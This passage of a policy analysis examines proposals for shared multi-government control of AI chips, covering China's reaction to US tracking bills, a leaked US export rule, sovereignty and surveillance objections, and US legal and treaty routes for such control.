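China's government reacted to American tracking proposals before Congress had passed any of them. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In its notice, the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claims that remote-shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

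Chinese officials see an American-controlled mechanism as a security threat. Their reaction doesn't show whether they would accept one that Chinese engineers helped design and that required a Chinese signature. If anything, the episode supports Petrie and colleagues' argument for an open design, since a company's denial did not settle the matter.

Later official statements have been about trade. After reports in July 2026 that the Senate would add the three export bills to the defense bill, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called on the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, and warned of arbitrary damage to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The statement addressed all three bills together, and two of them would cut off sales, so it is not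 good evidence of Beijing's view on tracking, let alone on shared control.

In Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), Yao Xu and Li Chenyao analyze a draft US rule that leaked in March 2026 and that the government withdrew about a week later. By their account, foreign buyers of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have qualified for a conditional exemption, while larger purchases would have needed US government approval. Above 200,000 chips, the rule would also have required investment in American AI and security assurances from the buyer's own government. If a GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, 1,000 of them running at 40% of their rated speed would take nearly a year to reach 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 200,000 would take less than two days.

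Yao and Li think the United States was moving toward "a global licensing system centered on Washington", in which a country's ability to train its own frontier models could depend on the White House. They expected that buyers would have to reveal their customers, business models and even the architecture of their AI models. American officials might inspect servers and logs in foreign data centers, which would then be managed like an American "enclave" on another country's soil. Even the smallest tier, combined with the Chip Security Act, could let Washington track chips at a European or Asian research institute.

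This reading is harsher than the evidence requires. The draft never took effect, and a White House official told Axios that it did not reflect President Trump's position. But American lawmakers have sometimes written things that such critics can cite. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), since superseded, began by stating that American technology should be the foundation of the global AI ecosystem in order to advance the foreign policy and security objectives of the United States and its allies.

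Shared approval would directly address Yao and Li's complaints about who decides, but it might not address their complaints about what a chip's owner must disclose and whom it must let into its buildings. A committee of five governments might ask for as much information as the US government would, and might also send inspectors. The analysis does not propose joint control as a remedy, so it is not evidence that Chinese scholars want it.

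### A border that already needs two signatures

Chip sales to China already need the approval of both the American and Chinese governments, although neither planned this as a shared system. In January 2026, the United States began to review exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Applicants had to identify remote users and limit total shipments to China to at most half of comparable shipments to American users. Tang and Tran cite reports that China approved only some imports, sometimes on condition that the buyer also purchased Chinese chips.

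Either side could block the trade, and little of it took place. By December 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. Several factors contributed, including politics in Washington, but the outcome also illustrates how easy it is to refuse under a two-of-two rule.

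The comparison is limited because a government can stop existing data centers by refusing an operating license but not by refusing an import. China may be willing to share control over imports because doing so gives up nothing it already has.

### Answering the objections by adding signatures

Shared approval seems best suited to answering the objection about sovereignty, since a government with a key takes part in decisions about its own chips. Governments elsewhere have also worried about American dominance. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) quote France's AI Commission as saying that provisions of President Biden's executive order on AI reinforced American dominance by slowing foreign development. Bernabei and her colleagues expected newer AI powers such as South Korea and the United Arab Emirates to be reluctant to join a US-led regime.

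Multi-party authorization would help only the governments that held a signing key. The rest would depend on several foreign parties instead of one. Even a government with a key would lose final authority over data centers on its own territory. If an Indian court ordered a data center to stay open and the other keyholders withheld the required signatures, the chips would stop working despite the court's order.

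Gomes, a special adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, uses the sovereignty argument to support on-chip controls. Most countries can't train frontier models and depend on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. If rich countries restrict those models for safety reasons, users will move to unsupervised systems and poorer countries will become more dependent on foreign cloud companies. Gomes would rather keep the models open and put safeguards in the chips, under an institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency. On this view, a jointly governed chip would give poorer countries more independence than they have now. The argument is weaker for countries that own few such chips, because they would still be using hardware that others control.

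Concerns about surveillance are harder to address with multi-party authorization. A rule that four governments must agree before anyone opens a log protects the log but does not reduce the amount of data collected. That amount may also grow. Tang and Tran describe a customer who avoids a monitoring threshold by renting many small clusters. If ten clusters can share the work, regulators may have to set the threshold about ten times lower. For a training limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that would mean monitoring jobs of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and comparing payments, identities and timing across accounts. Most of those affected would be ordinary companies and researchers. Some members of the working group replied that well-chosen thresholds could stay far above routine use.

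Part of the worry about abuse is that a country with sole control over access to advanced chips can ask for a great deal in return. Yao and Li point to the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American security conditions, including removing Huawei equipment, and committed to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade.

The voting rule would determine how much shared approval reduces what governments can demand for licensing a chip. If any one of five governments could license it, a buyer could go to whichever demanded least. Competition would limit the governments' demands, but it would also tempt them to license work that the others considered dangerous. If all five had to sign, each could set its own terms, and the buyer might have to meet all of them.

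Finally, chip makers fear losing customers. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify a chip's location, but argues that a government mandate would give the impression that America is tightening its control over the technology. Tang and Tran argue that each extra layer of monitoring gives companies in China another reason to switch to domestic chips, which shortens the period in which American controls have any leverage.

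Customers might trust a chip more if their own government had helped write its rules, but they could still prefer a chip with no lock. If American chips carried a lock controlled by five governments and Huawei's did not, the absence of a lock would be a selling point for Huawei. Shared approval removes this disadvantage only if every major producer adopts it, which no chip maker can arrange alone.

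### What American law allows

The United States can impose conditions on the chips it exports. Members of the working group that Tang and Tran consulted thought it "quite doable" to restrict the users and locations of chips in overseas data centers, because the restrictions could be terms of the export. Chips in American data centers are harder to restrict this way, because a foreign customer who rents them remotely never receives a shipment. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would make clear that export-control law covers some of this remote use. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers.

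None of these measures would lock the chips that American companies use for their own work in the United States. The Chip Security Act's main requirement applies to chips abroad, but most of the world's GPU cluster performance is in the United States. China would have no reason to join an arrangement that excluded chips in the United States, so the US government would need a separate legal basis for controlling them.

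A domestic mandate would raise questions that American courts have not settled. Bernabei and colleagues compare it to the 2016 dispute in which the FBI demanded Apple's help unlocking a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple challenged the demand, but the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the case, leaving it unclear whether the government could compel a company to give that kind of help. Bernabei and colleagues recommend collecting only what is needed to check a developer's claims, such as whether a run passed a compute threshold, and leaving out the training data. They also think companies might resist less than privacy critics expect, because leading AI labs have already made voluntary safety commitments and OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for an international verification agency.

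Neither the Chip Security Act nor the Remote Access Security Act would give foreign governments a say over American chips. The most likely route would be a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, followed by a law to carry it out. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial precedent. It allows international inspectors to visit private American chemical plants, and the law that implements it provides for a search warrant if the owner refuses. The inspectors can report what they find but have no power to shut a plant down.

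### No government has endorsed joint control

No government is known to have publicly endorsed a system in which several states jointly license AI chips or sign their rules. Gomes works for a regional government, but the paper is a personal argument and does not commit Brazil to anything.

Governments made two prominent sets of AI commitments in the autumn of 2026, and neither appears to provide for shared control of chips. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Nvidia, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The accord is voluntary and involves only one government.

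Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. Neither the United States nor China signed. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

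Outside auditors and incident alerts could give governments some practice in sharing information about AI, but governments would have to negotiate shared control separately. The nuclear precedent that Bernabei and colleagues describe was slow. Seven years passed between the first American proposals for international control of nuclear material in 1946 and Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. It took another three years to negotiate the IAEA's statute and one more for it to come into force. If governments began discussing joint control of AI chips in January 2027 and took as long, the agreement would take effect in 2038, two years after the later of Ansari's dates for when chip production might become too widespread to control.
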